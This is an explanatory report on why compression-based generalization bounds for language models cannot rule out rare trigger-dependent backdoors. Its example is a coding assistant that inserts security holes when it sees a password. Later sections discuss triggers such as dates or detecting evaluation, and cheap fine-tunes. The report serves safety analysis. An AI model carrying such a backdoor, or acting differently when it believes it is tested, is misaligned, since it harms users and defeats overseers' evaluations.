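# Why compression-based generalization bounds cannot rule out rare hidden behaviors such as backdoors

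## What does a compression-based generalization bound promise?

A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on a machine-learning model's average loss on new data, given its loss on the training data. A compression-based bound also uses the length of the model's description in bits. If a short description fits a great many observations, luck is a poor explanation, because there are few short descriptions and it is unlikely that any of them would fit by accident. Computer scientists have proved such bounds since the 1980s and have recently computed them for large neural networks, including language models.

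A backdoor is a behavior that appears only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model acts normally. Suppose a coding assistant writes sound programs but adds a security hole whenever the request contains a particular ten-token password (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes text). The password is the trigger, and adding the hole is the backdoor. The clean model is the same assistant without the backdoor, and it agrees with the backdoored model on every input that lacks the password. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines a backdoor as a modification that someone makes to a model. This report also uses the term for trigger-dependent behavior that ordinary training produces unintentionally.

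Whether a generalization bound can rule out the backdoored assistant depends on what the bound limits, which its short proof makes clear.

### Why choosing a model has a price

A loss scores a model's output on one input, with 0 for a perfect output and higher numbers for worse ones. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss an error rate. The training sample has m examples, which the theory assumes are independent draws from a single training distribution. The training loss is the average loss over those examples, and the expected loss is the average over the whole distribution, weighted by each input's probability. We can compute the training loss, but we can't compute the expected loss directly because we don't have the whole distribution. Langford (2005) points out in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that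 the independence of the draws is the only assumption in this theory that can't be verified, and that the strength of all the results depends on it.

If we choose a model before seeing the data, its training loss is a fair estimate of its expected loss. But training uses the data to choose the model, so the training loss can be misleadingly low. Imagine ten yes-or-no questions and 1,024 rules that answer by coin flip. Each rule has an expected error rate of 50 percent and one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten questions right. On average, one rule will have a perfect record, and a learner who picks the best scorer will almost certainly pick one with nine or ten right answers, even though it is no better than guessing. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the same danger in benchmarks that researchers reuse for years, choosing each new experiment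 based on earlier scores, and compares it to data dredging in the empirical sciences.

The solution is to add a penalty for choosing among many models. This penalty could be the same for every model and based on how many are available, but a computer can store so many models that it would dominate the bound. The Occam bound instead penalizes each model according to its description length, L(h), which is the number of bits needed to write down model h in a code that the analyst fixes before seeing the data.

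### Deriving the Occam bound

Start with a single model h, fixed in advance, and a loss that always lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that the training loss comes out much too low:

probability that (expected loss > training loss + ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

Let δ be the probability of failure the analyst will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)). For one model, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

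But the learner may end up with any of the models, so the limit has to hold for all of them at once. The proof uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each model's probability of failure were δ, the sum over millions of models would exceed 1 and the guarantee would be meaningless. The proof therefore divides a single δ among the models, giving model h a share of δ · 2^(−L(h)). A model with a 10-bit description gets about a thousandth of δ, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth.

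These shares must add up to no more than δ, which Kraft's inequality guarantees. The inequality applies to prefix-free codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where a description ends. For every such code, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all models is at most 1. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this by matching each codeword to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions begin with that codeword. A codeword of L bits has an interval of length 2^(−L). Since no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their total length is at most 1. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have intervals of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1.

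Without the prefix-free condition, the sum can grow without limit, because the 2^L strings of each length L would together add 1. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) show the usual fix in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, which is to convert an ordinary L-bit description into a prefix-free one of L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits. A 100-bit description, for example, becomes about 114 bits long. They add that the extra bits are unnecessary when the length is known beforehand, as with a network that has a fixed number of weights (its adjustable numbers) and a fixed number of bits for each.

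What remains is substitution. Put δ · 2^(−L(h)) in the place of δ in the margin for a single model, and ln(1/δ) turns into L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ). The chance that any model whatever breaks its own limit is at most the sum of the shares, hence at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every model h satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

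This is the Occam bound, and the square root is its complexity term. The inequality holds for all models at once, so it holds for the one that training selects, whatever the training procedure.

A model that makes no mistakes on the sample earns a better limit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the argument in full. If a model's true error rate is above ε, the probability that it nevertheless answers all m examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Setting this equal to the model's share of δ, and taking the union bound as before, gives

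expected loss ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Here the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where the general version shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

### A rule of 100 bits and 10,000 examples

Suppose a spam filter has a 100-bit description, the training sample contains 10,000 messages, and δ = 0.01. The description contributes 100 × 0.693 = 69.3 and the confidence level ln 100 = 4.6, for a total of 73.9. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.061, so the expected error rate is at most 6.1 percentage points above the training error rate. If the filter made no training errors, its expected error rate is at most 73.9 / 10,000, or 0.74 percent. Other description lengths give the following figures for the same sample and δ.

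| Description length | Margin above training loss | Limit with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (model fixed in advance) | 1.5 points | 0.05 percent |
| 100 bits | 6.1 points | 0.74 percent |
| 1,000 bits | 18.7 points | 7.0 percent |
| 10,000 bits | 58.9 points | 69 percent |

The bound in the last row is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. A 10,000-bit rule has one bit for every message in the sample, which is enough to memorize every answer, so a perfect training record does not show that the rule will work on new messages. The bound is informative only when the model is considerably shorter than the data it accounts for, and this is the sense in which compression supports generalization.

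Many real models fall between the two versions because they make a few training errors. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) proves an intermediate version for these models. The expected loss is at most (training loss + λC) / (1 − 1/(2λ)), where C = (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m and λ is whichever value above one half makes the result smallest. If the 100-bit filter misjudges 1 percent of its training messages, its expected error rate is at most 7.1 percent under the square-root version and 3.2 percent under the intermediate version.

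Choosing among many candidates adds fairly little to the margin of error in these formulas, because the number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. In one experiment by Bertran and colleagues, an AI agent proposes up to 50 models and learns after each one only whether it beat the best so far on 5,000 held-out examples. The number of possible histories of answers grows from one at the first improvement to about 14 million at the seventh, while the margin of error rises only from 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points.

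Two details of the guarantee are easy to misread. The probability 1 − δ applies to the draw of the training sample, not to the share of inputs on which the model does well. With δ = 0.01, at most one training sample in a hundred is so unrepresentative that the limit fails for some model. The weights 2^(−L(h)) form a simplicity prior, which halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, but the proof does not require simple models to be more likely to be right. A badly chosen code makes the bound weak but not false. As Langford emphasizes, the analyst must choose the code before seeing the training data, since otherwise anyone could assign the trained model a one-bit codeword and claim a very strong guarantee.

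Langford also proved that there is little room to improve the bound. For any prior weighting, sample size, number of training errors and δ, there is a learning problem on which some model reaches the limit, in its exact form, with probability almost δ. A stronger general guarantee must therefore use more information about the model or the problem.

### Origins, and the version for many models

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with any set of observations is enough for efficient learning. They used Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, now called PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, which requires the learner to find an approximately correct rule with high probability. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) made the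 connection to data compression explicit. Under its condition, for a target rule of a given size, the length of the learner's rule, L(h), may grow with the number of examples, m, but more slowly, so that L(h)/m goes to zero.

*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) recounts a partial converse that Board and Pitt showed in 1990. PAC learning implies learning by compression for classes of rules that are closed under exception lists, meaning that changing a rule's answers on a finite list of inputs gives another rule in the class. This condition is relevant to backdoors, which resemble an exception list attached to an otherwise good rule. In the theory of compression, adding exceptions to a rule only makes it a little longer.

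The square-root bound for an arbitrary weighting of models goes back to a 1998 paper by David McAllester, who then extended it from single models to a spread of models. The extension goes by the name of PAC-Bayes. The learner ends training with a probability distribution Q over models and draws a model from Q for each prediction. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

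average expected loss ≤ average training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m − 1) )

where P is the weighting fixed before the data and both averages run over Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), and it measures how far training has moved the weighting from its starting point. If Q puts everything on one model, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), which is L(h) ln 2 when P(h) is 2^(−L(h)), and the result is the Occam bound again, apart from small terms that make it slightly looser. The gain comes when many models fit about equally well. Suppose that P is uniform over all rules of 100 bits and that Q spreads evenly over 2^20 of them, about a million. The divergence is then 80 ln 2, and the learner pays for 80 bits instead of 100. PAC-Bayes also applies to models with continuous weights, for which no finite description exists. The quantity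 it limits is still an average, over models now as well as over inputs.

### An average, a single source, and a division by m

The bound limits expected loss, which is an average over inputs, but not the loss on the worst single input. If a model fails on every input of one kind and on no others, its expected loss is that kind's share of the training distribution. For the 100-bit filter without training errors, the limit is 0.74 percent. A filter stays within that limit if it misjudges 70 messages in 10,000 at random, or if it misjudges every message from one bank that accounts for no more than 70 messages in 10,000.

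The new data must also come from the same distribution as the training data. Theorists call these bounds distribution-free because they hold for every training distribution, but each guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the sample. Hoeffding's inequality compares a sample's average with the average over that distribution, and Blumer and colleagues define a rule's error under the same distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the assumption that old and new data share a distribution essential. The proof does not use the deployment distribution, which is the source of the inputs a model receives in use. If it differs from the training distribution (a distribution shift), the guarantee no longer applies without further assumptions. Yang and colleagues note that two models can fit the same training data and receive comparable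 guarantees while disagreeing on other inputs. The clean and the backdoored coding assistant are such a pair if the password never occurs in the training data.

Finally, the bound depends on description length divided by m. In the version for zero training loss, each additional bit raises the limit by ln 2 / m, or about 0.69 / m. For the spam filter, ten more bits raise the limit from 0.74 to 0.81 percent. Suppose the coding assistant runs on a language model with 70 billion weights at 2 bits each, and its developers score it on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its description length is at most 140 billion bits. Tokens in running text are not independent draws, so bounds for real language models replace Hoeffding's inequality with one that allows for dependence, but they still divide description length by m, which is now the number of tokens. L(h) / m is therefore at most about 0.117 bits per token,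 and one more bit of description raises it by less than a trillionth.

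## How tight are the bounds for real language models, and what do they cover?

For a long time, compression bounds were vacuous for neural networks, which usually have far more weights than training examples. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed an informative PAC-Bayes bound for small networks that classify handwritten digits. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues developed a theory linking how well a network generalizes to how far it can be compressed. The same year, Wenda Zhou and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous bound on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds for image classifiers in 2022, and in 2023 they computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models.

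The 2023 bounds treated each document as one independent draw, so m was the number of documents, and L(h) had to be very small to match. Training could adjust only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map expanded into changes to the network's weights. A random seed reproduces the map and the starting weights, so little besides the list counts toward the description length. The guarantee was valid, but under these restrictions even the best-scoring version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote ungrammatical text and was too poor to be useful.

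### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an observation. This makes m so large that ordinary compression of an ordinary model is enough. The paper uses LLaMA2, a family of language models whose weights Meta published in 2023, in versions that other researchers had already quantized. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few values, here stored in 2, 3 or 4 bits. The description length is the size of the quantized file after compression with the program gzip.

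The loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 10 bits for p = 1/1,024, and it has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. The proof needs a bounded loss. Lotfi and colleagues therefore smooth the predictions by mixing in a small share α of random guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

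smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α / V

LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Smoothing with α = 0.01 gives every token a probability of at least one in 3.2 million, so the loss never exceeds 21.6 bits. Smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token.

Because tokens are not independent draws, the proof compares the loss on each token with the loss to be expected given the preceding text, which is the token's context. The difference is zero on average, whatever came before. A running total of such differences is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets but may choose each bet in light of the earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to drift, and it has the same exponential form as Hoeffding's. Dividing δ among the models as in the Occam bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

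average expected loss in the observed contexts ≤ training loss + Δ √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

where Δ is the width of the range in which the loss can lie. For an error rate, Δ is 1. For the smoothed loss with α = 0.01, it is 21.6 bits.

### The complexity term for 70 billion weights

The 70-billion-parameter model in the running example corresponds to LLaMA2-70B. At 2 bits per weight, its description length is about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits. Multiplying by ln 2 gives 9.7 × 10¹⁰, to which the confidence level adds a negligible amount, about 20. With 1.2 × 10¹² tokens, the denominator 2m is 2.4 × 10¹². The quotient is 0.040, and its square root, 0.20, is the complexity term. This term adds 20 percentage points to the model's error rate, the share of tokens for which its top guess is wrong.

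| Model at 2 bits per weight | Description length | Complexity term | Reported limit on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ bits | 0.06 | 47.5 percent |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ bits | 0.09 | 47.9 percent |
| LLaMA2-70B | 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits | 0.20 | 58.3 percent |

Random guessing would be wrong 99.99 percent of the time, so all three limits are far from vacuous. The last figure is uncertain because Lotfi and colleagues give 58.3 percent in their summary, but in their full results they list 56.2 percent for this model and 58.3 percent for its chat version.

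The largest model has the weakest guarantee, even though it predicts best. Subtracting the complexity terms from the error bounds leaves about 41, 39 and 36 to 38 percent, which is roughly each model's error on the text itself. Going from 13 to 70 billion weights lowers that error by a few percentage points but raises the complexity term by eleven. In bits, the bound for the 70B model is between 6.1 and 6.4 per token, compared with 15 for random guessing. At α = 0.01, the complexity term alone would be 21.6 × 0.20 = 4.3 bits, so most of the bound comes from that term rather than from measured loss.

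Scoring a model on 1.2 trillion tokens takes too much compute, so Lotfi and colleagues estimated the training loss from 10,000 random tokens and added a margin for sampling error, about 1.2 percentage points when the loss is an error rate. The tokens come from the Amber corpus, a public collection of web pages, computer code, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. Meta has not disclosed what it trained LLaMA2 on, but the bound still holds because the proof does not require the model to have been trained on the text it is scored on. The "training distribution" in this guarantee is therefore the source of the Amber text.

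### Charging for variation instead of range

Azuma's inequality charges for the full range of 21.6 bits, although the loss on most tokens is only a few bits. Finzi and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied the prefix-free conversion above, replaced it with an inequality that depends mainly on how much the losses vary. They measure loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Let C be L(h) ln 2 / m, the description length per token in nats, leaving out a negligible confidence term. Their limit for the smoothed model is

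expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C)

The term C ln V allows for rare, very large losses. It is proportional to C, so it shrinks faster than the other terms as the data grow. The last term, √(2C), is part of the penalty for smoothing. Σ reflects how far the actual loss on each token departs from the loss expected under the model's own probabilities. When these departures are small compared with the range, Σ is at most about √2 times their typical size, and the analyst can calculate it from the available data.

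For the 70B model, C is 9.7 × 10¹⁰ / 1.2 × 10¹² = 0.081, and ln V is 10.4. Σ has to be measured for each model, but 2 is a reasonable value for illustration. The three terms are then 0.84, 0.57 and 0.40, which add up to a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, or 2.6 bits. That is much smaller than 4.3 bits but still large. With a gap of 1.8 nats, the geometric average of the model's probability for the correct token could be six times lower on new draws than on the training text.

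Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation increase data and weights together, at about 20 tokens per weight. If the number of bits per weight is fixed, C stays the same as the model grows. Finzi and colleagues found that the gap still shrinks, partly because larger models have less variable losses and tolerate coarser rounding. Their explanation is that the information a model absorbs grows more slowly than its number of weights.

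They estimated this information by adding up, over all of training, how much higher the model's loss was on each new batch than the finished model's loss. If this excess loss falls as m^(−β) with the number of tokens m, the sum grows only as m^(1−β). With β = 0.3, for example, training on ten times as many tokens leaves about five times as much information in the model, or about half as much per token. The sum is only an estimate because it does not correspond to a code from which anyone could reconstruct the model.

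### Descriptions shorter than the stored weights

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) supplies an actual code, which describes a network, the student, by the course of its training. At each step, the student generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A teacher network, which trains on real data, selects one batch for the student to train on, using a procedure that makes the selections follow the teacher's distribution. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code only records each selected batch's position in the list. Recording a position takes few bits when the student's distribution is close to the teacher's.

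For models of up to 1 billion weights, trained at 20 tokens per weight, the description takes about 1 bit per weight, and less as the models grow. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming the rounding does no damage. For a model with 247 million weights, trained on text split into single characters, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.26 nats per character. Nobody has calculated such a description for a 70B model. If one existed at 1 bit per weight, the 1.8-nat bound in the example would fall to about 1.1 nats.

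Writing out the description would require a search that grows exponentially with the number of bits in each message, but this doesn't weaken the bound, which depends only on the code's existence and length. More seriously, the guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher that learned from real text.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the sum of excess losses prequential regret, and proves that its expected value is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. The description uses a code based on how often the training procedure would produce those weights if the labels varied. The proof assumes that the trained model fits its labels well and that the weights do not practically identify those labels, which cannot be checked directly for a real network. The experiments covered 540 image classifiers but no language models.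 Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, while an earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.08.

Their bound on test error is weaker evidence than this correlation. It applies to a finite set of examples split at random into training and test sets, and the proof includes a penalty for specifying the split. Suppose a classifier makes no training errors and gets every test example wrong. A random split separates the examples in exactly this way with probability one divided by the number of possible splits. The theorem excludes only outcomes with probability below δ/2 divided by that number, so it does not exclude even complete failure on the test set, and the bound is vacuous.

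### What the bounds explain

The token-level bounds answer the old worry that large models might do well merely by storing their training text. Writing out one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, while the 70B model, at 2 bits per weight, has only 0.117 bits for each token in the corpus. It can store some passages word for word, but not most of the text, so its low loss must come largely from regularities that many passages share.

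Lotfi and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows each short sequence of tokens. They computed the same kind of bound for both while varying the number of preceding tokens each model could use.

| Preceding tokens available | Limit for GPT-2 (bits per token) | Limit for Markov chain (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
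| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | not computed |

Random guessing scores 15.6 here. When the table of counts covers two or more preceding tokens, it becomes so long that its penalty outweighs any improvement in prediction, while the limit for GPT-2 keeps falling. A lookup table therefore can't account for GPT-2's result. Lotfi and colleagues also trained small models on random number sequences and on sequences that followed short formulas, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the formula-based ones.

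The bounds do reflect memorization. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but the model's description grew fast enough to cancel the gain, and the bound was best after about one pass.

### Which average the guarantee limits

The token-level bound limits the model's average prediction error over contexts that occurred in the scored text. Suppose the corpus contains the words "The meeting will take place on", followed by "Monday". The bound covers how well the model would predict the next token if it were drawn again after the same words and came out as "Tuesday". The average is over all 1.2 trillion such positions. Lotfi and colleagues write that the guarantee holds for redrawn tokens in contexts seen at training, "but not on data with contexts that are different".

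They argue that the bounded quantity is still informative. Many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by repeating what it saw. An approximation of this quantity was also 97.9 percent correlated with accuracy on other language tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This correlation is modest support, because there were only four models and the larger ones were better at nearly everything. The restriction to contexts in the data does no harm in some applications. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change single positions, so the contexts they care about can be ones in the data.

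Bounds that count whole documents or problems do cover new contexts if these come from the same source. The 2023 bounds were of this type. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* applies a similar approach to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds the accuracy before this training by 9 to 51 percent in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. The proof assumes the training problems are drawn independently from one distribution.

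The token-level guarantee also applies only to the quantized and smoothed model. The original, with 16 bits per weight, has a much longer description and can behave differently. The guarantee doesn't cover text that a model generates in use either, because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next, and after a few sentences that context will rarely match anything in the corpus.

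A request containing the ten-token password is a new context for the coding assistant unless the same text appears in the corpus. If the password occurs nowhere in the 1.2 trillion tokens, no term in the average depends on what the assistant does after reading it. The clean and backdoored assistants then have the same training loss and the same average expected loss, so their bounds can differ only if their description lengths differ.

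## How many bits does a hidden behavior add, and how far does that move the bound?

One way to describe the backdoored coding assistant is to describe the clean one and attach an exception. The description is then a short program: if the request contains the password, add a security hole; otherwise, run the clean model. Its length gives an upper limit on the length of the backdoored model's shortest description:

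L(backdoored) ≤ L(clean) + L(trigger) + L(other behavior | clean) + c

The vertical bar means "given". L(other behavior | clean) is the number of bits that specify the security hole to a reader who already has the clean model. The constant c covers the fixed instructions that join the parts, and it depends on the programming language but not on the model or the password. The lengths add because the code is prefix-free.

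The inequality assumes that the code can express exceptions. A file format that only lists weights cannot, but an analyst can extend it with a one-bit prefix that is 0 for descriptions in the old format and 1 for descriptions with an exception. The prefix makes the clean model's description one bit longer. Each kind of description uses at most half of the total that Kraft's inequality allows, so the new code is valid.

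The clean assistant can also be described as the backdoored one with an exception that makes it write the program without the hole when the request contains the password. The lengths of the two models' shortest descriptions therefore differ by at most a few hundred bits, and the inequality doesn't show which is shorter. ARC points out a similar symmetry between a clean and a backdoored function. ARC breaks the symmetry in its formal model by drawing the trigger at random after fixing the clean function, so knowing the clean function doesn't shorten the description of the trigger.

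### The price of a ten-token password

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000¹⁰ ten-token passwords. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) counts possible prompts in the same way. Identifying one password by number takes 10 × log₂ 32,000 bits, or about 150. Few passwords have a much shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than passwords. Fewer than one password in 800 can have a description of under 140 bits.

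The hidden behavior can take fewer bits to describe than the password. The clean assistant can presumably write insecure code on request, so the description only has to supply the request. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures the description length of an image classifier's prompts by their probability under a language model. A prompt with probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits, so natural phrases take fewer bits than random strings. If each token of an eight-token instruction has a probability of about one in 32, the instruction takes 40 bits. Ten more bits can mark the description as having an exception and record the password's length. With the password itself, the total is 200 bits.

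A more awkward language might need a thousand bits for the joining instructions, which would make little difference to the result.

### The effect on the complexity term

Let T be the complexity term, √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)). Squaring both sides and differentiating with respect to L gives

dT/dL = ln 2 / (4mT)

For the 70B model, m is 1.2 × 10¹² and T is 0.20, so each extra bit raises the complexity term by about 7.2 × 10⁻¹³. Two hundred bits raise it by 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.000000014 percentage points. Because the confidence level contributes negligibly here, the rise simplifies to T × (added bits) / (2L). In percentage terms, the complexity term therefore grows half as much as the description.

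| Model | Sample size | Complexity term | Rise from 200 extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-bit spam filter | 10,000 messages | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| 7 billion weights at 2 bits | 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.064 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 13 billion weights at 2 bits | 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.087 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 70 billion weights at 2 bits | 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.20 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A 200-bit exception triples the spam filter's length and weakens its guarantee by 4.2 percentage points. That figure comes from the full formula. The derivative would give 5.7 points because it ignores the flattening of the square root, so it always overstates the effect of a large addition. The same exception is a tiny fraction of a language model's description, so it barely changes the bound, and the effect shrinks as the model grows.

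Scoring the 70B model on about 1,700 more tokens, a few pages of text, would offset the 200 bits. The margin that Lotfi and colleagues added for estimating the training loss from a sample of tokens is over 80 million times larger than the rise in the bound caused by those bits. The variance-based bound of Finzi and colleagues also barely changes. With the values used earlier for the 70B model, it rises by 2 × 10⁻⁹ nats per token, on top of a gap of 1.8.

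### Triggers the model already represents

An arbitrary password takes many bits to specify as a trigger because nothing in the clean model helps to describe it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) measures how inaccessible information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it from what one already has. In the paper's example, a reader who wants the text of *Hamlet* needs the whole play if they have nothing else, a one-line download command if they have internet access, and only the title if they have memorized it.

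The bits a trigger adds are counted from the clean model. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith considers a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, any of which could become its goal. Pointing to one of them takes at most 50 bits on average, since there are enough 50-bit strings to number them all. The same count applies to concepts used as triggers. Carlsmith offers the goal calculation as an aid to intuition and warns against relying on the picture of a model as a database of concepts.

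Dates are a plausible example of a trigger that a model already represents. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts such as "In 1960 there", where the tense of the next verb shows whether the model treats the year as past. In OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, they found a single direction in the activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) that carries this distinction. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the predicted tense changed to match. A backdoor could use the same value as its trigger.

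However, this switch would be imprecise. In the early layers, the direction responds to four-digit numbers that look like years even when they aren't dates. The models are also inconsistent about the current year. Prompting them with a different year changed the year they stated in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7 percent.

Another candidate is whether someone is testing the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They averaged the differences in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair addressed a model talking to a real user and the other addressed a model talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the resulting direction ranked a real user's message and a benchmark question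 in the right order more than 70 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). It also worked to some extent in the two base models they tested, which had not been trained as assistants. Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

Listing all the coordinates of such a direction would take far more than 150 bits, but a description can instead give the recipe for computing it. If the recipe uses sixteen pairs of short sentences, they come to roughly 250 tokens, or less than 4,000 bits even at 15 bits per token. Stating the condition in words, such as "the year is after 2030", and using the clean model to check whether it holds may take fewer bits. At the rate assumed for the instruction above, that takes about 40 bits, so a date can save around 100 bits compared with the password. That saving matters when simplicity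 is supposed to determine which model training finds, but it lowers the bound for the 70B model by only 7 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Codes that charge nothing for the backdoor

The calculation so far has counted the backdoor's bits separately, but the bounds that researchers compute for large models usually do not. Finzi and colleagues take the description length to be the number of weights times the number of bits per weight, so two networks of the same shape and precision have the same length, whatever their weights are. If the backdoor is in the weights, it adds no bits, because the clean and the backdoored assistant each take 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits.

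If the password never appears in the scored text, the two models' losses are equal too, so the bound is identical for both.

This happens because a fixed-length code gives every setting of the weights the same share of δ, including settings that produce gibberish, so it does not favor simpler networks over complicated ones of the same shape. The bound already covers the most complicated function that 140 billion bits can store, and a backdoor uses only a small fraction of those bits.

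This comparison assumes that the backdoor survives rounding to 2 bits per weight, since the guarantee covers only the rounded model.

For the LLaMA2 models, Lotfi and colleagues used the size of the quantized file after compression with gzip, so the clean and backdoored models would have only approximately equal lengths. Gzip finds repeated strings of bytes and gives common symbols shorter codes, regardless of what the network computes, so the backdoored file could come out slightly longer or shorter than the clean one. Even a one-megabyte difference in a file of about 17 gigabytes would change the error bound by only 0.0006 percentage points.

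### If the network stores the behavior wastefully

The inequality limits the length of the shortest description of the backdoored model, but gradient training doesn't search for short programs. A real network might spread the password check and the hidden behavior over many weights, using far more than 200 bits. The derivative implies that a million extra bits would raise the complexity term for the 70B model by 7.2 × 10⁻⁷, moving an error bound of 58.3 percent to 58.30007 percent. Raising the bound by one percentage point would take about 14 billion bits, a tenth of the model.

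Research on compact fine-tuning suggests that many changes in behavior need far fewer than a million bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, by training only 13 numbers. Fixed random matrices and the model's original weights determine how these numbers alter the network, so anyone who has the original model and the procedure needs only the 13 numbers to reconstruct the new model. The numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and they raised the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 percent.

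This result depended on reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, or about 208,000 bits at the upper end. The model probably also had much of the skill beforehand, so the small update may have done little more than bring it out. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure programs might likewise need only a small update if the assistant already knows how to write them.

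Somewhat larger updates still add little to the bound. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) trained an adapter for a 32-billion-weight model that changes weight matrices only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. It recovered 73 to 90 percent of the reasoning performance achieved by retraining all the weights. According to Morris and colleagues, an adapter of this type for an 8-billion-weight model has at least 3 million numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 48 million bits, which would add 0.003 percentage points to the 70B model's error bound.

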